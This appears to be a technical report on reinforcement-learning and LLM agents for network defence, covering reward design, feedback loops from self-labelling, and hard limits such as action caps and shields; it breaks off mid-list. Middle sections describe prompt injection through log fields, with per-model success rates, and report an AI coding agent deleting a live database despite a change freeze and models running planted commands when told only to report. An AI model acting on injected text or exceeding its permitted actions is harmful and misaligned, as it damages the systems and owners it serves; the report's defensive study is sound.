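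When the attacker moves first, the best possible score is 0.90, because the attacker attacks in 90% of steps and always succeeds before the defender can respond. Random order is harder because the attacker sometimes moves twice in a row, and it also made training less dependable. On 50 machines, agents trained in random order with the sparse positive-negative reward averaged 18.04, though the best scored 0.94. The best agent trained with the complex dense reward scored 27.34. Part of the difficulty came from the learning algorithm. When Bates and colleagues replaced PPO with another standard method, DQN, agents trained in random order averaged 1.23 across all network sizes with the sparse positive-negative reward and 8.24 with the complex dense reward.

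### How far the sparse rewards' advantage extends

Bates and colleagues recommend sparse rewards by default, provided that the rewards match the defender's goal and the agent receives them often enough to learn. Frequency matters because, with the sparse negative reward, an agent meets fewer disasters as it improves and so gets less information about how to improve further.

The Yawning Titan results are more informative about how agents learn than about how a reward should weigh actions against security. The simple dense reward doesn't penalise actions, yet with PPO it did about as badly as the complex one. The sign of the reward doesn't explain the difference either. On ten machines, an agent that received 0 for a clean network and −1 otherwise did about as well as one that received +1 and 0, while rewarding the agent for every clean machine gave results close to those of the other dense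 rewards. Agents seem to learn more easily from a simple signal that they receive early and often.

The score also ignores the disruption that defending causes. When the attacker moved first, agents trained on the two best sparse rewards restored a machine in all 100 steps, compared with 81 for the complex dense reward. Restoring machines this often keeps intrusions short, and sparse rewards don't penalise it, but users would get little work done if their machines were constantly being wiped. When the order of moves was random, agents trained on the sparse positive reward restored machines 59 times, compared with 81 for the complex dense reward, so sparse rewards don't always produce more disruptive agents.

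MiniCAGE is the more realistic gym, and its results are mixed. The figures below are averages per episode, except the first two rows, which give the number of machines compromised at a time.

| Outcome | Sparse positive | Sparse positive-negative | Sparse negative | Standard CAGE 2 reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised machines | 1.29 | 1.35 | 2.77 | 1.41 |
| Compromised machines, worst 5% | 3.11 | 2.93 | 3.64 | 2.02 |
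| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.28 | 2.56 | 4.93 | 0.03 |
| Takeovers of the operational server | 0.33 | 3.94 | 11.55 | 8.12 |
| Takeovers of enterprise machines | 1.31 | 2.72 | 2.25 | 21.80 |
| Takeovers of user machines | 20.64 | 22.16 | 1.07 | 4.20 |
| Restorations | 66 | 75 | 29 | 86 |

The sparse positive reward does slightly better than the standard reward on the main score, but their 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly (1.24 to 1.34 and 1.31 to 1.51, respectively). Its worst cases are clearly worse than the standard reward's. It confined most intrusions to user machines, which Bates and colleagues consider better aligned with security goals, but the attacker disrupted the operational server about nine times as often as under the standard reward. The two rewards whose only penalty was for this disruption led to the most disruptions.

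Which agent is better depends on how harmful a disruption is relative to a takeover, a judgement the sparse reward was supposed to avoid. Suppose the operational server were the company's payment server and each disruption cost £1,000,000. The sparse positive agent's extra 0.25 disruptions per episode would cost £250,000. It prevents about 28 takeovers of enterprise machines and the server, so it is the better choice only if preventing each one is worth more than about £9,000. That figure excludes the 16 additional takeovers of user machines.

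Bates and colleagues suggest that further tuning might reduce the disruptions. They also consider that sacrificing enterprise machines may be the best way to protect the server, but call that untenable in practice. A company that would lose far more from a stopped server than from several compromised office machines might disagree.

The agents trained on the standard reward were also weak, which is a further reason for caution. They lost an average of 99 points per episode on that reward (0.99 per step), while the PPO agents trained by Martinez and colleagues lost 21.5 against the same attacker. Kiely and colleagues report that four entries to the original competition that also used PPO to train a single policy lost between 17 and 30. The change of simulator is unlikely to explain such a large gap, since *CybORG++* reports almost identical scores in MiniCAGE and the original gym for six pairings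 of fixed attackers and defenders.

Restorations alone account for about 86 of the 99 points, although each one carries a one-point penalty under the reward these agents were supposed to maximise. The agents had evidently not learned to maximise it well. Bates and colleagues used the default training settings without searching for better ones, so their results don't establish the best policy that the standard reward can produce. Tuning might also help agents trained on sparse rewards, and nobody has compared carefully tuned agents of both kinds.

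Bates and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Real attackers adapt and don't take turns, and the experiments covered only some of the possible dense reward designs. Calculating the score requires knowing exactly which machines are compromised, which is possible in a simulator but not on a live network. Sparse rewards work well partly because each episode starts with a clean or nearly clean network, so the agent earns rewards from the start. If training started in the middle of a widespread intrusion, an agent might go a long time without earning any. The researchers varied the turn order only in Yawning Titan, so it is unknown how sparse rewards would perform in MiniCAGE with unpredictable timing.

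A sparse reward is worth including among the company's candidates. The company should train several agents on each candidate reward and compare the agents on separate counts of intrusions, interrupted work and payment outages, because a single total would hide the trade-offs among these harms.

### Teaching an agent about its own harm

Ligo and colleagues propose two ways of making training take account of the damage that a defender itself can do. One is to subtract the agent's expected harm from its reward:

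$$r'_t = r_t - \sum_i p_i c_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the action causes harm $i$, and $c_i$ is the cost of that harm on the reward's scale. In the company's case, 91% of alarms are false and wrongly isolating the payment server costs £200,000, so isolating it on an alarm carries an expected harm of £182,000. If the simulator already charges for sales lost in this way, designers have to remove that charge or the agent will pay twice.

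This is practical for common mistakes whose costs the company can estimate. A simulator can produce any number of wrong isolations and identify every healthy machine, but designers must supply the cost of each mistake. If they overlook the rare laptop isolation that costs far more than £500, they will set the charge too low, and the agent will isolate laptops too readily, however well it learns.

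Their other proposal borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which one model produces imitations and another learns to distinguish them from real examples. The defender would learn to choose actions that a second model could not distinguish from a collection of acceptable ones. This could capture standards that are hard to express as numerical values, but Ligo and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis and haven't tested it.

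The second model would learn what acceptable actions usually look like rather than what makes them acceptable. If most of its examples were laptop isolations, it might approve isolating the laptop that sends out invoices and reject an unusual response that was right for a new attack. The defender could also learn to exploit the second model's mistakes, just as it can exploit a badly chosen penalty.

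The shortage of records of harmful defensive actions limits both proposals. The company could start collecting its own by recording every action that an analyst reverses, along with the machine affected and the length and cost of the interruption. These records would still leave out mistakes nobody noticed.

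## Tracing how an agent's actions affect what it learns next

Unnoticed mistakes do more harm once an agent learns from records of its own work. Operational feedback is the effect that a deployed agent's actions have on the data it later observes or is retrained on. This feedback comes from the activity the agent stops, the verdicts it records, the analysts who check those verdicts and the attackers who adapt to the agent.

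### Activity that the agent stops

Suppose the agent sees a laptop sending a large encrypted file to an unfamiliar address and isolates the laptop. The file may be customer data being stolen or a designer's video going to a new client. Isolating the laptop stops the transfer in either case, and the company won't learn which it was unless someone investigates.

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, where an earlier decision determines which cases get a known outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail, where a court can find out whether a defendant it released went on to offend, but not whether one it detained would have.

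Medicine has a closely related problem called verification bias. Doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients who already seem ill, and *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that accuracy figures based only on those patients can be wrong for everyone else. The company's figures will make the agent look worse than it is if analysts investigate mainly the isolations that staff complain about, and better than it is if they investigate mainly the most alarming cases.

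### Verdicts that become labels

Retraining requires a label for every event, and the easiest one to obtain is the agent's own decision. Suppose the company's agent isolates 110 laptops in one day, 10 of them rightly and 100 wrongly. Employees call the help desk to get back online, but only 5% of those wrongly cut off report that the alarm was a mistake. The company corrects those 5 records and stores the other 105 isolations as attacks, so 95 of the 105 (about 90%) have the wrong label.

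| | In reality | In the stored records |
|---|---|---|
| Right isolations | 10 | 105 |
| Wrong isolations | 100 | 5 |
| Share that are right | 9% | 95% |
| Average result of isolating the payment server at that rate | Loss of about £92,000 | Gain of about £940,000 |

Anyone who relied on these records would conclude that the agent is ready to isolate the payment server, since only 17% of its alarms need to be correct to justify that action.

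The wrong labels also make the next model's test results misleading. A perfect detector would flag only the 10 real attacks, so it would appear to miss 95 of the 105 attacks in the stored labels. A copy of the old agent would appear to catch all 105, with 5 false alarms. If the company replaces a model only when a new one does better on recent data, it will reject the perfect detector.

Suppose that all 100 wrong isolations involve a remote-support program that 200 healthy laptops run every day, so the old agent flags half of them. After staff correct 5% of the flagged records, the stored data contain 95 "attacks" and 105 harmless events. A model trained on these records estimates the chance of an attack at 47.5%, although the true chance is zero. Isolating a laptop is worthwhile at any probability above 1%, so the new agent isolates all 200. Staff again correct 5% of the records, leaving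 190 "attacks", and the following model estimates the chance at 95%. It still isolates all 200 laptops, and retraining on each new day's records changes neither the estimate nor the number of isolations.

Training a model on its own verdicts, known as pseudo-labelling, has both failed and succeeded in malware detection. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) describes DroidEvolver, an Android malware detector that updated itself this way. When other researchers retested it with a realistic mix of malware and harmless apps, its performance suddenly collapsed, an effect known as self-poisoning. Their improved version also deteriorated quickly when it had only its own labels to learn from.

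ADAPT keeps the original, independently labelled examples in every month's training data and adds only the model's high-confidence predictions. It sets separate confidence thresholds for malware and harmless files because malware changes more. It consistently beat competing methods on five collections of Android, Windows and PDF files. *LFreeDA* (Li and Bertino, 2025) adapted to new Windows malware without any new labels and matched leading methods that had the true labels of 300 new samples.

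Self-labelling can therefore work, but these researchers used fixed collections of files, so a detector's verdict had no effect on which files it saw next. An agent with response authority affects its later observations through the actions it takes.

### Analysts who agree and attackers who adapt

Human review corrects few of the agent's mistakes if analysts defer to the agent. Suppose they check all 110 isolations, confirm the 10 right ones and overturn only 20 of the 100 wrong ones. The company then stores 90 events as attacks "confirmed by an analyst", although 80 of those labels (89%) are wrong. That is barely better than the 91% that were wrong before review, but engineers now have more reason to trust the labels.

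LLM agents can make their errors look more credible. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026) tricked agents that diagnose and repair faults in computer systems into accepting false explanations. The agents often added accurate details of their own, such as the exact version of the server software, which Pasquini and colleagues expect to make reviewers less suspicious. Analysts would avoid this influence if they judged the raw evidence before seeing the agent's verdict, but that takes longer.

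Attackers respond to the agent too. Suppose it isolates any laptop that contacts many machines in quick succession, as intruders often do when exploring a network. Intruders learn to explore slowly, and soon almost all the fast exploration in the new training data comes from the IT department's inventory software. The next model therefore learns that fast exploration is harmless, which lets intruders speed up again.

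### When repeated retraining settles

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a theory of this kind of feedback. It calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it was meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let $\theta$ stand for a model's parameters, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the data that arise once that model is in use, and $\ell$ for its error on one example. Each round of retraining finds the model with the lowest average error on the data that the previous model produced:

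$$\theta_{k+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_k)}\left[\ell(z;\theta)\right]$$

A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model. It is optimal if no other model has a lower error when each is tested on the data it produces.

One of their examples, with numbers added here, shows the difference. A coin's bias depends partly on the forecast. If the forecast probability of heads is $0.5+\theta$, the coin lands heads with probability $0.7+0.2\theta$. A forecast of 50% produces heads 70% of the time, so the next forecast is 70%. Later forecasts rise to 74%, then 74.8%, and settle at 75%, where forecast and outcome agree. This forecast is stable, with an average squared error of 0.188. But a forecast of 83% has a lower error, 0.183, because it makes the coin land heads more often, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

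Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, distinguish learning, which fits a model to current conditions, from steering, which changes the conditions to make them easier to predict. A defensive agent could steer by keeping every unusual laptop offline, which would reduce its errors. A model that is optimal in the technical sense of minimising error may therefore still be bad for the company, unless the measure of error includes the disruption.

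Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles if the data do not react too strongly to changes in the model. The distance from the stable model $\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}$ after $k$ rounds is then at most

$$\|\theta_k-\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}\| \le \left(\frac{\epsilon\beta}{\gamma}\right)^{k}\|\theta_0-\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}\|$$

Here $\epsilon$ measures how far the data shift when the model changes, $\beta$ measures how strongly a shift in the data affects training, and $\gamma$ measures how sharply the error rises as the model moves away from its best setting. If $\epsilon\beta/\gamma$ is below 1, the distance shrinks every round. In the coin example, each round shrinks it to a fifth of its previous size.

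The guarantee that retraining will settle requires an error function with a single, clearly curved minimum, which neural networks generally lack. It also requires that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. An agent that isolates every machine scoring above a threshold can violate this second condition, because a tiny change in score may take a machine offline.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that stable models are easier to find and certify than optimal ones, because the main methods just retrain the model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under somewhat different conditions, all stable and optimal models are close together. But Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data it produces never contradict it. For example, the agent that isolates all 200 laptops running the remote-support program passes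 every test of stability.

That agent also has selective labels, which make the theory much less reassuring. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) describes a lender that learns only from the loans it approves. Every applicant would repay, but the lender approves only one group, which makes up 10% of applicants. Its model has a single weight, so raising one group's score lowers the other's. Each repayment therefore raises the predicted chance of repayment for the approved group and lowers it for the other 90%. Retraining pushes the weight as far from its correct value as the model allows, even though the lender's decisions have no effect on who would repay.

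### How attackers can use the loop

An attacker may get the agent itself to do the damage by staging an alarm. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the main threats to an LLM agent that responds to security alerts. The attacker may also be able to choose when the agent acts. In the experiments by Pasquini and colleagues, more than 100 web errors in a minute triggered the agent, and an outsider could cause those errors by requesting pages that didn't exist.

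An agent that responds to every alert is the easiest to exploit. Nyberg and colleagues tested a handwritten rule that did this, and it blocked the attacker effectively but caused a lot of disruption. If an attacker provokes the agent into isolating the payment server, the company may also store the server's normal traffic as an example of an attack, which makes the next isolation easier to provoke. Koutidis and colleagues built a system that limits the number of actions in each cycle and waits before repeating an action on the same target. These limits reduce the disruption but don't correct the labels on wrongly stored traffic.

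A patient attacker can instead gradually change what the agent treats as normal, which Hoffman describes as habituating a detector to the attacker's presence. Suppose a detector flags a laptop if its uploads rise more than 20% above the previous week's, and otherwise uses the new week as its baseline. An intruder who increases the laptop's total uploads by 10% a week never sets off an alarm, and after 26 weeks the laptop is uploading about twelve times as much as before. A detector that kept the original baseline would flag the laptop in the second week, when uploads are 21% above normal, but it would also flag an employee whose uploads had grown for legitimate reasons.

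Attackers can also falsify the reports that an agent uses to judge its own success. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that chooses software libraries by how often they have worked. An attacker submits false reports that a secure library failed and a malicious one succeeded, and the agent starts recommending the malicious one. Engineers can look for a single source that submits far more than its share of reports, such as 90% of the bad reports about one tool. An attacker who spreads the reports across many accounts would be harder to spot.

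### Misleading text in logs

An attacker can mislead an LLM agent even if the agent is never retrained, because logs contain text that outsiders write. The log entry for a failed login includes the username somebody typed, and a web server logs the address a visitor requested. An attacker can put instructions or false explanations in these fields, and the model has to tell them apart from evidence.

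*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested this on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, with 120 malicious log entries in each condition. Telling the model outright to ignore its instructions never got an attack classified as harmless. Text written as if by a security administrator succeeded 68% of the time when the system had no defences. When the task was to summarise the log, text that imitated the end of the log and a final verdict succeeded 96% of the time, usually by making the model omit or play down the attack. The strongest defence cut the average success rate over all tasks and types of text from 26.6% to 11.8%.

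The danger is greater when the model can run commands. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) gave eight models cloud logs with planted harmful commands and told the models they could investigate and fix problems. The test system intercepted the commands before they ran. Each model had 160 trials with planted commands and 50 with harmless logs.

| Model | Noticed the planted text | Issued the planted command | Issued any dangerous command | Issued a dangerous command after harmless logs |
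|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6% | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 9% | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 10% | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 21% | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Models that detected an attack did not always respond safely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued the planted command, but in almost a fifth of trials it issued a different one that Shah's software classed as dangerous. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes removed the obviously malicious part of a command and issued the rest. When Shah told the models to report their findings without fixing anything, seven of them issued the planted command in fewer than 2% of trials, but Llama still did so in 30%. Shah ran the tests in April 2026, and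 several of the developers have since released stronger models.

An attacker can manipulate an agent more effectively with a false explanation than with an order. Pasquini and colleagues planted text that gave a plausible cause for the errors and a harmful "fix", such as installing an older program with known weaknesses. In 180 trials with agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the agents adopted the attacker's fix 90% of the time. Ordinary injected orders failed every time in the setting easiest to attack. The researchers also cite earlier work in which intruders with more access steered reinforcement-learning defenders by altering logs and alerts.

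The defence finds the fields that outsiders can write to and replaces their contents with neutral placeholders before the agent reads them. None of the attacks succeeded after that. The placeholders did little harm to the agents' normal work, because fault diagnosis rarely depends on what users typed. Security work often depends on that text. If an attacker tries to break into a database by typing commands into a web form, a placeholder would hide the evidence.

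Koutidis and colleagues kept the text and screened it with further calls to a language model. This raised the share of planted instructions caught from 25% to 94.5%, with one false alarm in 1,000 harmless log lines. It also raised the median time per request from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds on their single computer, and they concluded that the system suits delayed or human-approved responses better than immediate ones. Using a smaller model to decide which requests needed full screening cut the median to 0.18 seconds but caught only 58% of the planted instructions.

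If planted text gets an attack classified as harmless and the company stores that verdict as a training label, the next model learns from that error.

### Automated tools that react to one another

A company may run several automated tools, and each can misclassify another's actions as an attack or a fault. For example, if the agent wrongly isolates the payment server, a reliability tool may detect the outage and move customers to a backup server. If the agent then detects a sudden rush of connections to this usually idle machine, it may isolate the backup as well, stopping all sales even though both tools followed their own rules.

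Tools can also appear to confirm one another's mistakes. If the agent shares its verdict through a threat feed, a second product may block the same address because of it, and the agent may then count that block as independent evidence. If two independent detectors agreed, the company's alarms would be right 99% of the time, but if one detector copied the other, they would still be right only 9% of the time. Hoffman warns that errors could also spread on a larger scale if a vendor's central model exchanges updates with models on its clients' networks, because an attacker who corrupts one client's model could corrupt the others through the central model.

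Kott calls for a protocol that hands control between an agent and a remote operations centre, and coordinates them when both are active, so that their actions don't interfere. The company could apply the same idea to its tools by tagging every automated action with the tool that took it and the alarm that triggered it. The agent could then recognise that its own isolation action caused the rush to the backup server, and would not count a copied verdict twice. This works only if attackers can't forge the tags.

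### Remedies and what they cost

The most useful protection is a test set labelled independently of the agent. Analysts draw a random sample from all activity, judge the raw evidence without seeing the agent's verdict, and keep the results out of training. Real attacks are rare, so the company has to add examples from past investigations and staged exercises. On this set, the perfect detector would beat the old agent. Building the set takes skilled work, and the company has to keep adding to it as attacks and normal activity change.

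Random review of low-risk decisions takes less work. If analysts investigate 11 of the 110 laptop isolations each day, chosen at random, after ten days they will have reviewed 110 and found about 10 to be correct. That puts the true share of correct isolations between about 5% and 16%, far below the 95% in the stored records.

Some isolations will remain unclear because the agent stopped the activity too early. The company could leave a few randomly chosen flagged laptops connected while an analyst watches them. During office hours, when an analyst can respond within twenty minutes, this would add little expense beyond the analyst's time, because isolating the laptop first had no advantage over waiting. Overnight, each laptop left connected would cost the company about £4,050 on average.

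Random review is almost useless for finding missed attacks. The company's detector lets through roughly a million events every ten days, and about one of them is an attack. Analysts who checked 100 of those events a day at random would find a missed attack about once every 27 years. Staged attacks measure misses much better, although they cover only the methods that the testers think of.

Delaying labels gives evidence time to emerge. The company might wait a month before recording an isolation as an attack, in case an investigation clears the laptop. Waiting helps only if somebody investigates, and it leaves the model out of date. Alam and colleagues warn that delays in labelling new malware leave users exposed, so they use the model's own labels as a stopgap.

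Reweighting makes the investigated cases stand in for the rest. If analysts review a random tenth of isolations, each reviewed case counts ten times in training, so 10 wrong isolations and 1 right one represent 100 wrong and 10 right. This takes almost no extra work once the reviews exist. The company could also estimate 100 wrong isolations by giving each of the 5 staff reports a weight of 20, but only if it knew the reporting rate and the people who reported were typical of those who did not.

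Reweighting cannot correct for a kind of case that nobody ever checks. Valdrighi and colleagues simulated lending over 400 rounds of retraining and found that an established correction, which combines reweighting with predicted outcomes, gave steadily worse results. This was perhaps because the lender rejected everyone below a threshold and so never saw whether any of them would have repaid. Their own method treats each missing label as uncertain within a range and trains for the worst case. It stayed closest to the model trained with every label, but the main experiments assumed that the lender knew how quickly the chance of repayment changed between similar applicants. One way to estimate this is to accept a small random group of applicants.

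Finally, a person can review each update before it goes live. The reviewer checks where the new labels came from, tests the model on the protected set and looks at which decisions have changed. The reviewer would easily notice a jump from 100 to 200 isolations of laptops running the same program. They would not easily notice a slow shift if they compared each model only with the one before it, so they should also compare it with a much older version. Review delays every update, including those that respond to a new attack.

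### Freezing the model or letting it learn

Freezing a model, so that it is no longer retrained, prevents it from learning its own mistakes or an intruder's gradual changes. But a frozen model becomes less accurate through drift, and attackers can keep probing it for weaknesses that remain unfixed. Hoffman argues that defences against persistent attackers may have to learn while in use, and that attackers will try to corrupt that learning.

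In the company's example, a frozen agent would wrongly isolate about 60 more laptops a day if its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to 0.16%, in proportion to the drift that Zaro measured. The agent that trained on its own verdicts wrongly isolated 100 more after a single update. Retraining on independently checked labels could avoid both increases, so the quality of the labels matters more than how often the company retrains.

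For laptops, the company should freeze the model between reviewed updates and run an older version alongside it, without authority to act, to reveal slow shifts. It can retrain early when a new kind of attack appears, as long as the new labels come from investigations. The payment server has far fewer confirmed cases, and mistakes there do much more harm, so the agent there should not learn automatically from its own isolations.

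An LLM agent's behaviour can change even when its model is frozen. One of the two agent designs that Pasquini and colleagues attacked can draw on a memory of its past failures when it plans later actions. The company would have to review what the agent writes to such a memory as carefully as it reviews training data. Even an agent with no memory would read whatever an attacker put in the current logs.

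## Setting hard limits on what the agent may do

Good data, a realistic simulator and a well-chosen reward make harmful actions less likely, but a trained policy can still choose one. A hard constraint is a limit enforced outside the learned policy, so the policy cannot override it. If the agent's commands cannot reach the payment server, no poisoned record, badly set penalty or planted log entry can make the agent isolate that server.

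A written instruction gives no such protection. Ghanem describes a 2025 trial in which an AI coding agent deleted a live database despite a declared freeze on changes. The vendor responded by separating live data from development data, improving its recovery system and adding a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. In Shah's tests of LLM agents, at least one model issued planted commands despite being told only to report findings.

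### Seven kinds of limit

The table lists the limits from simplest to most demanding. Several use a gateway, a small program that receives each command from the agent and either refuses it or passes it to the tools that carry it out.

| Limit | What enforces it | What it guarantees | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted credentials | The login system of each tool | The agent's account cannot exceed its permissions | Another account's password |
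| Lists of permitted actions and protected machines | The gateway | No forbidden command reaches a protected machine | An outdated list, or a different command with the same effect |
| Action caps | A counter in the gateway | No more than a set number of actions in a given period | Separate counters for separate agents |
| Automatic expiry | A timer in the tool that carries out the action | The action ends on time, even if the agent has crashed | Actions that nobody can undo |
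| Preconditions | A check in the gateway just before the action | Certain facts were true at the moment of the check | Forged facts, or facts that change a second later |
| Shield | A checker with a model of the network | In the model, no permitted action leads to a forbidden state | Differences between the model and the network |
| Formal verification | A proof completed before use | A program or design has a stated property in every case | A false assumption, or a badly chosen property |

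Restricting the agent's credentials is the easiest limit to add because companies already limit their staff this way. The agent gets its own account with only the permissions it needs. But permissions can be broad. If a security product has a single permission for isolating machines, an account that can isolate a laptop can also isolate the payment server. An LLM agent that reads files might also find an administrator's password in an old script.

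Lists allow finer distinctions, and a list of what the agent may touch is safer than a list of what it may not. If the agent can isolate everything except listed servers, it can isolate a new server until someone remembers to list it. Allowing it to isolate only listed laptops avoids this problem. The company also has to consider the effects of the commands it allows, because an agent that cannot isolate the payment server could still stop sales by blocking the bank's address or disabling the account that the server uses to reach its database.

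Preconditions suit actions that are acceptable only in certain circumstances. Before the agent wipes a server, the gateway could confirm that a recent backup exists and that someone has successfully restored a machine from it. Ghanem would let an agent isolate a production machine without case-by-case approval only if the company has automatic restoration and has tested it. The gateway should get these facts from a source other than the agent, because an agent that has misread the situation may be wrong about them too.

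Formal verification can cover every possible input, which testing cannot. Ghanem gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which has been proved to meet its specification. The proof holds only if the compiler, the hardware and the start-up code work correctly, and the specification itself could still be wrong. The company should start by verifying the gateway, because a program that counts to 20 is far simpler than the neural network whose commands it checks.

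Ligo and colleagues describe a rule that aborts or reverses forbidden actions. In their example, an agent has learned to shut down an oil pipeline whenever someone gains unauthorised access to it. A community may depend on that pipeline for heating on a cold day, so the rule could cancel the shutdown or undo it.

Aborting a command is usually better than reversing it. If a gateway blocks the shutdown command, the heating stays on. Reversing the shutdown helps only if something detects the shutdown, the pipeline can restart quickly and the interruption has done no lasting damage. But if the intruder is about to cause an explosion, keeping the pipeline running may be worse than shutting it down, and a rule based only on the weather would still block the shutdown.

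### A cap of 20 isolations an hour

Suppose the gateway lets the company's agent isolate at most 20 laptops in any hour. If each wrong isolation costs £500, the cost of wrong isolations is at most

$$20 \times £500 = £10{,}000 \text{ an hour.}$$

The agent's 110 alarms a day come to fewer than five an hour, so the cap would rarely interfere with normal work. It would matter most after something like a faulty software update that makes 1,000 healthy laptops look infected. An uncapped agent could then do at least £500,000 of damage within a minute, whereas the cap would give the company an hour to notice the problem before the cost exceeds £10,000.

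This bound holds only if the cost estimate is right. If one wrong isolation in 100 cuts off an important machine and costs £500,000, then 20 wrong isolations cost nearly £110,000 on average, and a single one can cost 50 times the supposed maximum. A cap limits the number of mistakes but not the cost of each one, so the company still needs to find its most important machines and protect them by name.

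The estimate also assumes that employees get their laptops back soon. An agent that isolates 20 laptops an hour and never reconnects them would have 480 offline after a day. If every isolation expires after an hour, no more than about 20 laptops are offline at once. The agent can renew an isolation if it has new evidence, but each renewal should count towards the cap, or it could keep the same laptops offline indefinitely.

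Small flaws in enforcement can undermine a limit of 20 laptop isolations per hour. If the counter resets on the hour, the agent can isolate 20 laptops at 10:59 and another 20 at 11:00. If the company runs two agents with separate counters, together they can isolate 40 laptops per hour.

Attackers can also exploit the cap by triggering 20 false alarms, which uses up the hour's allowance and leaves the agent unable to isolate the laptops they really want. Suppose an attacker then takes over five of those laptops. In office hours, an analyst steps in within twenty minutes, and the damage is about £5,000 per laptop, or £25,000 in total. At night, with nobody there to step in, it could reach £50,000 per laptop, or £250,000 in total, which is 25 times the harm the cap was meant to allow.

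A higher cap makes this attack harder but allows the agent's own mistakes to do more damage. A cap of 40 would force the attacker to stage 40 alarms, but it would also raise the limit on damage to £20,000 an hour. The company could instead reserve five of the 20 isolations for the strongest alarms and call an analyst once the agent has used ten. The reserve helps only if strong alarms are harder to fake than weak ones.

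### Training with a limit on cost

Constrained reinforcement learning builds a limit into training. At each step the agent receives a cost $c_t$ as well as a reward $r_t$, and the training algorithm looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t c_t\right] \le d$$

where $d$ is the highest expected total cost that the designers will accept. With an ordinary reward, designers have to guess how many points a harmful action should cost. Here they set the limit, and training finds a penalty $\lambda$ that keeps the agent within it:

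$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\bar{C} - d)\right)$$

$\bar{C}$ is the average total cost in the latest batch of episodes, and $\eta$ sets the size of each adjustment. The penalty rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls once the agent is under it.

A limit on average cost doesn't forbid a single disastrous action. Suppose the company sets the limit $d$ at £10,000 a day. An agent that wrongly isolates the payment server one day in 50 costs £200,000 on that day but only £4,000 a day on average. The agent meets the constraint, with £6,000 a day left over for wrongly isolating laptops.

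*Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (Silva, 2026) also set limits for each episode. Teams of five agents defended the CAGE 4 network for 500 steps, with limits of 50 restorations, 20 firewall changes and 10 false-positive responses. The adjustment size $\eta$ was 0.01, so a batch averaging 355 restorations per episode would add about 3 points to the penalty for each restoration.

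Every team trained on reward alone exceeded the restoration limit in every episode, and one averaged 355 restorations. A team of the same design with constrained training averaged 15.5 and exceeded the limit in 0.3% of 600 episodes. A more elaborate team averaged 48.2 and exceeded it in 13.8% of episodes. The unconstrained teams were an easy comparison, because the two published CAGE 4 defenders that Rice and colleagues examined ordered far fewer restorations.

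Both constrained teams also had a check that blocked further restorations once the team had used its 50. A team could still exceed the limit because the check compares each agent's proposal with the allowance left at the start of the step. If one restoration remains, all five agents can order one at once and take the total to 54. This probably explains some of the breaches by the elaborate team, which averaged 48.2 restorations and so seems to have often come close to the limit. Once the check starts blocking restorations, the team cannot restore any machine that the attacker takes later in the episode, which is the same problem the company has after 20 false alarms.

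The false-positive limit is weaker than its name suggests. Silva counts a restoration as a false positive only if the agent could see no alert, so restoring a healthy machine because of a false alarm doesn't count. By that definition, none of the company's 100 wrong isolations a day would be a false positive. Silva reports breach rates measured in a simulator and claims no formal guarantee.

Training can also address the weakness of averages more directly by giving extra weight to the worst episodes. Silva's elaborate team was meant to do this, but the published formula subtracts the relevant term, which would give the worst episode in each batch slightly less weight.

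### How a shield works

A shield is a checker that blocks or replaces any proposed action that could lead to a forbidden state. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review of the method, describes it as a way to make an agent provably safe both during learning and in use. Unlike a list of forbidden commands, which applies to each command in isolation, a shield also accounts for what the attacker could do next.

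Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026), in *Shielded Analysis*, computed one for a model network with a gateway, a web server, a workstation, a database and a backup server. Each machine is clean, secretly compromised, known to be compromised, isolated or destroyed. The attacker and defender take turns, and the attacker can attempt to destroy a machine at most twice. The calculation has five steps:

1. **List every position.** The five machines have $5^5 = 3{,}125$ combinations of states. Recording whose turn it is, whether the safety rule still holds and how many times the attacker has tried to destroy a machine brings the total to $3{,}125 \times 2 \times 6 \times 4 = 150{,}000$.
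2. **State the rule.** The database and the backup must never both be compromised or destroyed, and at least three machines must stay active, meaning neither isolated nor destroyed.
3. **Mark the positions that break the rule.** There are 100,000 of them.
4. **Work backwards.** Mark any position from which the attacker has at least one move to a marked position, and any from which all the defender's moves lead to marked positions. Repeat until there is nothing left to mark. This took four rounds, marked another 26,270 positions and left 23,730.
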